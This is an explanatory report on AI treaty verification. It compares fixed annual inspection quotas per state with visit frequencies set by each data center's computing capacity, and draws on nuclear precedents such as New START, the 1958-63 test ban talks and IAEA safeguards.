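# Annual inspection quotas and per-facility visit rules for declared AI data centers

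## What inspectors would check, and two ways to set how often

An international agreement to limit AI development would need a way for members to check on each other. Arms control has long relied on on-site inspections, in which a state reports where it keeps the items a treaty limits and foreign or international inspectors visit to check the report. For AI, inspectors would visit data centers, which house the specialized chips used to train and run large models. The treaty would have to set how often inspectors may visit. It could cap the number of visits each country accepts per year, as New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did. Or it could give each data center its own visit frequency, based on its computing capacity.

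No such treaty exists, but there are drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full treaty text with commentary. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and their draft aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely. A treaty with a more modest aim would face much the same inspection problem. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

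### Why data centers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits computation instead. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. Its size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Under the draft, states ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models of mid-2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require advance approval.

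The machines that perform computing operations are easy to spot, even though an inspector cannot see the operations themselves. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Computing capacity is commonly measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. An "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity from any type of chip. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can pick out the power lines that feed a load that large.

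Computation is only a proxy for danger, though, and the same amount can become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a data center too small to matter when states sign an agreement could matter a few years later. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, which data center inspections could not police.

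### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The draft puts the United States and China in charge of the whole arrangement, and its authors conceded in 2025 that the political will was missing. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

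At their November summit in Shenzhen, the US and Chinese presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. A government can accept a bilateral understanding while opposing a global regime. The most specific point came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders want humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors could not verify human involvement by counting chips.

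Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Independent checks could one day include visits to data centers, but the reported terms of the compact and of the US-China talks do not go that far. How often inspectors should visit is therefore still a question for people who draft treaties before there is demand for them.

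### What a state would declare

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires declaration of any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, an amount that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough. Chips also count together if fast network links join them or if they work on the same job, and a separate limit on total memory makes it harder to split a large training run among many small clusters. The authors chose 16 partly by working backward from the training limits. At good efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so an owner just under the threshold could reach the monitored range but would find a banned run impractical.

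States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. Each state sends an updated version at least every 90 days. A planned transfer of chips, even within one country, requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors may observe it. Broken chips count as working until that body certifies their destruction.

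Inspectors can use the register and the transfer notices to work out which chips a facility should have on any day of the year. A team that arrives 80 days after the last update adjusts the old list for the transfers approved since then and compares the result with the chips in the racks. A chip missing without notice is itself a violation, so nobody has to prove what it was used for elsewhere.

The draft also bars states from spreading their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it allows the technical body to order them to consolidate. With fewer sites, the same number of inspectors can visit each one more often.

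### What happens on a visit

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest description of the inspectors' work, adapting the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. Baker describes these checks to show that they are possible, without recommending them as policy.

The inspectors' basic task is to match chips to the register. They draw a random sample of serial numbers from the list, the operator takes them to those chips, and they confirm that each one is there. Sampling makes this manageable even in an enormous building. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a facility lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a sample of 300 finds a gap about 95% of the time. If only 50 are missing, the same sample finds a gap about 14% of the time,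 even though 50 H100s amount to three times the draft's threshold for declaration. Baker points out that random sampling works well when the violation involves a large share of the items. An operator might also claim that a missing chip left for another site yesterday, so Baker suggests a minimum period for which a facility must hold its chips before shipping them on.

Inspectors would also look for chips in the building that are not on the list. They would count the chips in the server rooms and read a selection of serial numbers. They would take chip-detection equipment through the areas that are supposed to hold no chips, and compare the building with its declared plans in case someone has added a room. Meanwhile, other inspectors would watch the exits so that staff could not remove hardware from one room while the team was checking another.

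To check for tampering, inspectors would take another random sample and examine the hardware itself. This matters if the treaty relies on features built into the chip, such as an identifier that owners cannot alter or a mechanism that records how they use the chip. It is the least mature of the inspection tasks. Baker wrote in 2023 that inspectors still lacked methods that were secure, affordable and protective of private data. Two years later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, and they thought the most relevant estimate was two to five more years of development.

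The last task is to examine usage records. Under the draft, operators may have to declare what jobs their chips have run, and the technical body can rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. Measurements of power use and network traffic provide another check. With the methods of 2025, training requires much more communication between chips than inference (running a finished model), so heavy traffic between machines at a facility that declares only inference could indicate undeclared training.

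Usage records are the only thing inspectors check that covers the time between visits. Counting chips, searching rooms and checking for tampering show the facility's condition only on the day of the visit. A chip could be intact, on the register and in its proper rack after spending the previous month on a banned training run. If the usage records were complete and impossible to forge, one visit a year might be enough to check the whole year. The easier they are to falsify, the more the frequency of visits matters.

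### Routine visits, challenge inspections and hidden sites

All of this describes routine inspections, which are visits to declared data centers when no one suspects a violation. A challenge inspection follows from a suspicion and may take place at a declared or undeclared site. Under the terms set by Scher and colleagues, the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the call for a challenge inspection, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during the wait. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. A state has to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and routine visits do not count toward that limit.

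Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires consensus on an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. On a plain reading, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other will most want to look.

Rules about routine visits cannot cover hidden data centers, because a state does not declare them. Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, once used a system designed mainly for declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to having nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret facilities. In three of them, it did so mainly or only because of tips from national intelligence services.

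How hard a data center is to find depends on its size. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. By their figures, a site with 1,000 H100s, which intelligence services might miss, could reach the draft's training ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

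Routine inspections help a little against hidden sites, because matching serial numbers makes it risky to move chips from a declared facility to a secret one. Matching doesn't help against chips that were never registered, and there may be many of these. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

### Two rules for routine visits

An annual quota is the maximum number of routine inspections, q, that a state must accept in a year, wherever its facilities are. In a hypothetical country with 40 declared data centers and a quota of 10, inspectors choose where to make the 10 visits. The visit rate, the average number of visits per facility per year, cannot exceed 10/40, or one visit every four years. Coverage, the share of facilities inspected at least once that year, cannot exceed 25%, and it will be lower if inspectors visit any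 site more than once.

A per-facility frequency rule sets the number of visits each data center receives a year according to its computing capacity. Suppose that 2 of the same country's 40 facilities are very large, 8 are medium-sized and 30 are small, and that the rule prescribes four visits a year for a very large one, one for a medium one and one every three years for a small one. The country then receives 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 visits in an average year. These numbers, like the quota of 10, are invented, and a frequency rule is not inherently stricter than a quota. As a country builds more data centers, the total number of visits grows under a frequency rule, whereas a quota keeps the total fixed, so each facility is visited less often on average.

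Either rule can leave the inspection dates unspecified. Baker recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times, so "four visits a year" could be an average rather than one visit each quarter.

Published proposals mostly leave the frequency of routine visits open. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in days for register updates and transfer notices, a deadline in hours for access, and a yearly cap on challenge inspections, but no number of routine visits. They have less need of one because their draft relies on continuous verification at declared sites. They also expect negotiators to settle many details outside the main text, much as the IAEA agreed its inspection arrangements with each country separately. The draft allows closer monitoring at facilities more likely to do AI work, but sets no visit schedule for them. Baker's outline of the inspections also sets no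 interval between them. Anyone who wants a figure for AI data centers therefore has to infer it from older treaties or calculate it, and the figure has to account for training runs that last only weeks, fast construction of new facilities, very unequal national stocks of chips, and the temptation to use inspections as harassment.

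## The case for a fixed annual quota per state

Nuclear negotiators have argued over how many inspections to allow since the 1950s, usually by proposing annual quotas. A government that agrees to a quota knows the maximum number of inspections it will face in a year. The number can be the same for both sides, which makes it easy to explain to a legislature, and both can plan staff and budgets around it. The inspecting side still chooses where to go, so the host has to assume that inspectors might visit any declared site next.

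### Three or seven

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a compromise in a letter to President Eisenhower in May 1959. Khrushchev argued that if the parties fixed a number of visits in advance, they would not have to vote on each one. He thought the number could be small, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect" on the signatories.

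Each visit would have followed a suspicious event, so these were closer to challenge inspections than to routine ones, but the bargaining still shows how governments arrive at a quota. In June 1959, American officials discussed a budget of 100 visits a year, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission objected that even 100 would leave about 95% of the smaller tremors unchecked. A month later, a scientific panel considered whether to inspect a percentage of suspicious events or a fixed number. By May 1960, officials had settled on 20% of the unidentified tremors above a certain magnitude, or about 20 visits a year. The Soviet Union offered three that July. The United States was willing to go as low as 12 in 1961, and came down to between eight and ten in 1962.

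The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in late 1961. Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, at two or three visits, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering a quota only to reach an agreement. American and Soviet envoys then met ten times in January 1963 before the Soviet side ended the talks, according to the *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

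Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections a year on February 18. The negotiating instructions, published as the Office of the Historian's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, made the offer conditional on rules for the visits. The United States and Britain would choose which tremors to inspect. A team of 20, including 14 American and British technicians, could search up to 500 square kilometers for up to six weeks, and longer if it needed to drill. The Soviet Union could keep the team out of buildings it reported as sensitive defense installations. Seven such visits, one after another, could have kept foreign teams at work in the Soviet Union for 42 weeks of the year, so a quota limits intrusion only if the treaty also limits what happens on each visit.

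In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws lessons for AI from the standoff between the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and the American demand for seven. He argues that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev saw no technical need for any visits, which supports Daley's account of the Soviet number. The American number had a partly technical basis. It began as a 20% sample of the tremors that seismographs could not identify, and by 1962 new research had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions than American experts had believed, so the same sample would require fewer visits. But seismology could not show that 20% was the right share. Daley's account best fits the last American concessions, when Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or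 even five visits while his envoys held out for more.

Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, thought two quotas offered a way out. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with little of military interest, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. Wiesner proposed 15 visits over five years for the whole country and a separate quota of 10 for the Kuriles, with no more than four of the 15 and three of the 10 in any one year. Khrushchev could then have said that he had held the national quota to an average of three visits a year, while Kennedy could have said that his inspectors could make seven in a single year.

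Nothing came of it. In March, Khrushchev had told the British ambassador that he would not add a single visit and that the inspectors would be spies. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors. The number of visits was probably not the only obstacle. Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented a full ban even if the two sides had compromised on the number. Wiesner, in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, called the number the principal issue but complained that Washington had no clear position on many of the others.

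The episode also weakens the claim that a quota is easy to ratify, since it shows that opponents can easily attack a simple number. Conservatives in both American parties criticized Kennedy's inspection terms as too weak, and he could not count on the support of his own military chiefs.

### New START's 18 visits

Nearly half a century later, the United States and Russia agreed in New START to allow each side 18 inspections a year. The treaty limited their long-range missiles and launchers, their heavy bombers, and the warheads on those missiles and bombers. The details of the quota are in *New START ABA*, the American article-by-article analysis of the treaty.

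Ten of the 18 were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles and bombers that were ready for use. Inspectors compared the weapons at the base with the declared totals, and they counted the warheads on one missile of their choice or the nuclear weapons on up to three bombers. The Federation of American Scientists records that START I, the 1991 treaty, had also allowed ten warhead inspections a year. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Inspectors there checked weapons that were not ready for use, or confirmed that the host had destroyed or converted the ones it said it had.

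The inspecting side chose the site and could keep its choice secret until the team had landed. It gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming. Within four hours of arrival, the team leader told the host which of the sites assigned to that airport the team would visit. The host then had 24 hours to get the inspectors there and one hour to stop the movement of missiles and bombers at the site, so a base commander with something to hide would have had about an hour to move it.

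Limits on repeat visits spread the inspections across bases. Inspectors could make a second Type One visit to no more than two bases a year, so a side that used all ten visits saw at least eight bases. Other limits made the burden predictable. Only one inspection could take place in a country at a time, a team had at most ten members, and most on-site work had to end within 12 to 30 hours. The warhead count at a missile base could take as long as necessary. The host paid for food, lodging and transport, and could temporarily exempt a site in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster or a military operation unrelated to the other party.

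The negotiators also kept a host from using up the quota by obstructing visits. If the host failed to get the team to the site in time, the team leader could cancel without losing the visit. If the host reported that fewer than half of a base's ready land-based missiles were present, the leader could choose another site or go home, also without losing a visit. A quota for data centers would need similar rules, for example for when an operator says that most of its chips are away for repair.

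Both sides used most of their allowance. By October of the treaty's second year, American teams had carried out 14 of their 18 inspections and Russian teams 12, according to the official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Visits stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed by February 2023, when President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017, updated 2024). The treaty then expired without renewal. The right to 18 visits was useful only while the host honored it, and the same would apply to any other inspection rule.

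### Why so few were enough

START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, so New START's 18 looked like a cut. Supporters of the new treaty, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, replied that inspectors now had 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 across four former Soviet republics under START I. They quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, who said there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility. By raw count, the rise is smaller, from 0.40 visits per site per year (28/70) to 0.51 (18/35). Mullen's claim works if each Type One visit counts double, which gives 28/35, or 0.80. There was some reason to count that way, since some of the new inspections gathered information that would have taken two under START I, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

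Even so, a Russian site could expect American inspectors only about once every two years. Between visits, the two sides had other sources of information. They maintained an extensive database of the weapons, their locations and their technical features, and updated it every six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). Each side had five days to report most changes. It also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite. Each missile had a unique identifier, which inspectors could check against the records.

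Nuclear forces also change slowly. Silos stay where they are, and a new submarine base takes years to build. A state would gain little by putting extra warheads on a missile for a week, so a violation worth committing would probably last long enough for inspectors to have a fair chance of finding it.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* criticizes the treaty's verification and lists what START I had provided, including permanent monitoring at the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles and flight data from every missile test. New START had no such permanent monitoring and limited the exchange of flight data to five launches a year. START I's 28 visits were therefore supplemented by more monitoring and data than New START's 18.

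*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. START I ranked first with 58.7 and New START second with 56.8. The paper attributes their ranking to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. The score depends on weights the researchers chose and measures what the agreements provide for, so it cannot show that 18 visits would have caught a cheat. The symmetry does help to explain why equal quotas were acceptable, since 18 visits each looks fair when the two arsenals are of similar size. If one country has ten times as many data centers as the other, its facilities are visited at a tenth of the rate unless the treaty makes quotas proportional to holdings.

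### From missiles to chips

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call New START's small number of highly structured inspections a "suggestive precedent" for data centers, referring to their focus on counting and checking specific hardware. They do not compare a quota with other rules or suggest a number of visits, and the precedent is useful only to the extent that the conditions that would support it are in place.

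AI chips are most similar to missiles in record-keeping. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires register updates twice as often as New START did, along with advance notice of transfers. An inspector with a current list of chip serial numbers could do much the same job as one with a list of missiles.

Satellites would be much less useful for checking a notice that chips will be moved than for checking one about a missile. They can find a large data center, but they cannot track its contents. A long-range missile leaving a factory is hard to disguise, whereas a truck full of servers looks like any other truck.

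The number of sites depends on which facilities the treaty covers. New START had 35 sites on the Russian side. If a country had to declare 1,000 data centers, 18 visits a year would reach each one about once every 56 years. The 1,000 is an invented figure, but a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents could produce a long list. A treaty that covered only the very largest data centers might have a list as short as New START's, but it would leave smaller ones to other methods.

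The biggest difference is in what inspectors can see. A New START team could count four warheads on a missile declared to carry three, but data center inspectors cannot count a chip's past computations. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect unauthorized training only if chips kept logs of their activity, and they list doctored logs as a way to evade inspection. A banned training run can also finish within weeks, long before a visit that comes every second year. New START is therefore a fairly good model for a treaty that limits how many chips a state has and where it keeps them, but it is a good model for a treaty that limits training runs only if the logs are trustworthy.

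Baker gives a reason to accept a modest quota anyway. He points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. He recommends that AI verification also begin with a limited system that states can expand when they have the political will. Money should not be the main obstacle, since by his rough calculations inspecting data centers would cost at most about what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. A quota suits this approach because negotiators can raise one number without redesigning the rest, although Khrushchev refused to raise that number in 1963.

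### How a small quota can deter

Ten visits a year to 40 data centers could deter cheating, even if they look symbolic. Eisenhower's officials faced the same complaint about the test ban. In March 1959, his acting secretary of state said Washington would have to live with an "imperfect" system, and that the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START negotiations, told the Senate that knowing the other side had a significant ability to uncover false declarations would deter each side from cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

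The argument fits on one line. Suppose a state has N declared data centers and inspectors visit q of them in a year, chosen at random. Let d be the chance that a visit to the right site reveals the violation, G what the state gains by cheating at one site, and C what it loses if caught. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating does not pay when

(q/N) × d × C > G

With 10 visits, 40 sites and inspectors who never miss a violation (d = 1), the chance of being caught is one in four, so the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter a violation. If inspectors notice only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the penalty must be more than eight times the gain.

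All of this depends on the host not knowing where inspectors will go. If it knew the ten sites in advance, it could cheat at the other 30 with no risk. Secret, random selection means inspectors could visit any of the 40. Cheating at more sites also raises the odds that inspectors will visit one of them. If a state breaks the rules at four of the 40 sites, ten random visits will include at least one of the four about 70% of the time. If a violation continues at a single site for five years, there is a 76% chance that inspectors will visit that site in that time.

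Inspectors can do better still by visiting the most tempting sites more often. Suppose again that a visit always reveals a violation, and that cheating is worth 60% of the penalty at each of the country's 2 largest data centers, 20% at each of 8 medium ones and 5% at each of 30 small ones (these figures are invented). To deter cheating everywhere, the annual chance of a visit to each site must exceed that site's percentage. If all 40 sites had the same chance, the inspectors would need more than 40 × 0.6 = 24 visits a year. If each site's chance were instead just above its own percentage, they would need just over 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.05 = 4.3 visits on average, so a quota of five would be enough. This saving is the best argument for letting the inspecting side choose the sites.

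We can use the same inequality to see when a quota fails. New construction raises N, which lowers the chance of a visit. If the operator can finish a banned run and falsify the logs before anyone arrives, d is close to zero and extra visits add almost nothing. C may be small too, because other governments may be unwilling to impose a treaty's penalties on a great power.

The gain from cheating may also be too large for any quota to offset. Daley raises the possibility that a big enough lead in frontier AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. Neither q/N nor d can be greater than 1, so if G exceeds C, even visiting every site every year would not deter cheating. Inspections could still help if they exposed the project early enough for other states to stop it, because the cheating state would then lose much of what it hoped to gain.

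## The case for visit frequencies set by each facility's compute

A data center with a million advanced chips can finish a training run in three days that would take one with 10,000 chips most of a year. Inspectors want to make sure that no banned run starts and finishes between two visits. Since the speed of a run depends mainly on how many chips the facility has, inspectors should set a visit frequency for each facility, with shorter gaps between visits for those with more chips.

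Under a quota, inspectors can also concentrate on the largest sites, but they may run out of visits. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Monthly visits to one such site would use 12 of the 18 inspections that New START allowed each year, and monthly visits to two would exceed the quota, leaving none for other sites. A frequency rule avoids this because each additional large site increases the number of visits allowed.

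### How long a banned run takes

Let H be the treaty's limit on the size of a training run, in FLOP. Let a be the number of operations one chip can perform in a day at full speed, u the utilization (the share of full speed that a real training run achieves), and C the number of chips. The facility then performs a × u × C operations a day, and the time it needs to reach the limit is

t = H / (a × u × C)

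An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a is about 8.64 × 10^19. This example uses 10^26 FLOP for H, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) called an emerging standard for deciding which AI models need extra scrutiny. With u at 0.4, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day and reaches H in 289 days.

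| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Visits a year that leave no longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 126 |

The last column is 365 divided by t in days. If visits are never more than t apart, inspectors will be at the site during any banned run, though they still have to recognize it. The run could be nearly complete by then, and other states would presumably want to know sooner. Halving the gap between visits doubles their number, so a run can be at most half finished when inspectors first arrive.

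Inspectors would visit the largest facilities in the table every third day, so it would be simpler to station them there permanently. They would visit the smallest only once every eight years, which is probably too seldom. The formula covers only training at the declared site, but an owner could also move chips from a small facility to a hidden one, and inspectors who counted chips every eight years would notice far too late. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum visit frequency for small sites.

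The required visit frequency depends heavily on the treaty's limit on training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which makes every time in the table 100 times shorter. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 2.9 days, and one with 100,000 in about seven hours. No schedule of visits could be frequent enough, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Frequencies based on compute therefore suit a treaty with a high limit, since a low one would require close to constant observation of all but the smallest declared facilities.

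### How the IAEA does it

The IAEA has long tied its inspections of civilian nuclear sites to the amount of nuclear material at each one. It measures this in "effective kilograms", which reflect how useful the material would be for a weapon. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% count as one effective kilogram. The H100-equivalent is a similar unit, since it puts fast and slow chips on one scale.

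The closest precedent for a frequency rule is a table for reactors in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/66*, a set of inspection rules that took its present form in 1968. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram of nuclear material gets no routine inspections. One with between one and five gets at most one a year, and the maximum then rises by one for every further five kilograms, to 12 a year at 60. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times. Within these maximums, the IAEA also considers the type of reactor and whether the country can extract plutonium from used fuel. The table for data centers has a similar range, from almost no visits to monthly visits and then constant access.

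Most countries now have agreements that follow a later template, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, written for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its paragraph 80 limits inspectors' working time instead of the number of visits. The unit is the person-day, a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 of them make a person-year. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities, the annual maximum depends on the type of facility and on E, the greater of its inventory and its annual throughput in effective kilograms.

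| Type of facility | Maximum person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, but at least 450 |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E |

In the second row, a plant with 900 effective kilograms can receive 900 person-days of inspection a year, and one with 3,600 can receive 1,800, so four times the material brings only twice the inspection. Inspection also grows more slowly than material in the third row, because every facility starts with 100 person-days. Going from 100 to 1,000 effective kilograms raises the maximum from 140 person-days to 500. For reactors and sealed stores, the maximum stays the same once the quantity exceeds five effective kilograms.

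The template gives no reason for the square root. The closest it comes is the principle in paragraph 79 that inspections should be no more intensive than inspectors need to keep continuous track of the material. A plant in the second row gets at least 450 person-days, more than enough for one inspector to be there every day of the year. At about 1,330 effective kilograms, the maximum covers one inspector around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts. An inspector already watching the material go in and out does not need a second inspector when the amount doubles.

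Random sampling, which paragraph 81 mentions, may be another reason. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, the same number of spot checks detects the loss about as reliably at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000. But this holds only when inspectors are looking for a missing percentage. If they must detect the loss of 1,000 chips at a site of any size, the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the site.

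Copying the square root into a rule about how often to visit data centers would be a mistake. A facility with 100 times as many chips finishes a banned run in a hundredth of the time, so ten times as many visits would still leave gaps long enough for ten complete runs. The square root might suit the size of the inspection team, since counting a sample of chips and reading logs need not take 100 times as many people at a site 100 times as large.

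For a facility with more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material, the IAEA instead bases the number of visits on how quickly it aims to detect a diversion, according to its safeguards glossary. Those detection targets are related to "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that conversion time doesn't include the time needed to transport the material or assemble the weapon. The detection target is three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for natural uranium, which needs much more processing.

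Conversion time is the nuclear counterpart of t, and it is the best support for compute-based frequencies because the agency with the most experience of routine inspections also considers how long a violation would take. The main difference is that t depends on the number of chips, so a state can shorten a training run by adding more, whereas conversion time depends on the kind of material and doesn't fall when a state stores more plutonium in the same building.

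After the agency discovered undeclared nuclear activities in the 1990s, it began to plan inspections for each country as a whole rather than only facility by facility, taking into account what the country could build and how well it cooperated. Where it has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect some facilities less than its standard criteria would require. The limits in paragraph 80 still cap inspection effort, but inspectors often need less than the maximum. A rule for data centers could likewise base the maximum on compute and use a country's record to determine how much of it inspectors use.

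### Who wants to focus on large sites

Several writers on AI verification favor concentrating on large facilities. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties and propose a global network to monitor computing remotely, with on-site inspections as a second layer. Those inspections would follow anomalies or requests from member states, or be "routine visits to top-tier facilities". They don't define the top tier or say how often inspectors would visit.

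Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would start with national rules that impose more scrutiny on developers who use more compute. Small developers would escape the burden, and companies with the money for frontier training could afford to comply. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive regular reports on how operators use the chips. Inspectors might later visit to compare the reports with the hardware and check that nobody had tampered with it. In his plan, an international agency would try out such inspections only after it had agreed on safeguards and begun to monitor whether countries follow them.

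The draft by Scher and colleagues is a less clear case because it allows closer monitoring at facilities more likely to do AI work, so a site's likely use counts as well as its size. Scher and colleagues also expect that fewer inspections will be needed once tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can show what the chips are doing. If those mechanisms work, a very large data center could need fewer visits than a medium-sized one with older chips.

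None of these proposals ties a number of visits to an amount of compute. They support giving large facilities priority, but the figures in the table above come only from the formula. Still, anyone who thinks the top tier deserves routine visits has to decide where that tier begins and how long inspectors can safely stay away, and t is a reasonable answer to both questions.

### What to measure

The formula uses operations per second, which is also Scher and colleagues' main measure. They say other chip features, especially fast memory, also affect training but matter less than speed. An inspector can calculate a facility's total from the chip models and quantities on its register.

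Memory is useful as a second test for which clusters must be declared, because it limits the size of the model that a group of chips can hold. A treaty based only on operations would encourage owners to pair slow chips with a great deal of memory, so the draft also requires an owner to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, the amount in 16 H100s. But memory would be a poor basis for visit frequencies, because one site could be several times faster than another with the same memory, and so could finish a banned run much sooner.

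Outsiders can estimate a data center's electric power without entering the building, but power is a less reliable guide to compute because chips keep getting more efficient. Belfield projected in 2024 that a data center for the largest training run of 2030 might hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents and use 5 gigawatts. That is at most 500 watts per H100-equivalent, including the rest of the building, while an H100 alone uses 700. A tier that began at 100 megawatts would therefore start at a higher level of compute each year. Power also doesn't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. It works better as a check on what sites report. A site that reports 10,000 H100s but draws enough electricity for 50,000 would need to explain the difference.

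Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests making such checks easier with an inventory that lists a data center's memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems as well as its chips, much as nuclear operators itemize the material they hold. An operator who left chips off the list would then have to hide the matching cooling and network equipment too. Krawec rates the idea as hard to put into practice soon because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list, but a treaty with an inspectorate would provide such a body.

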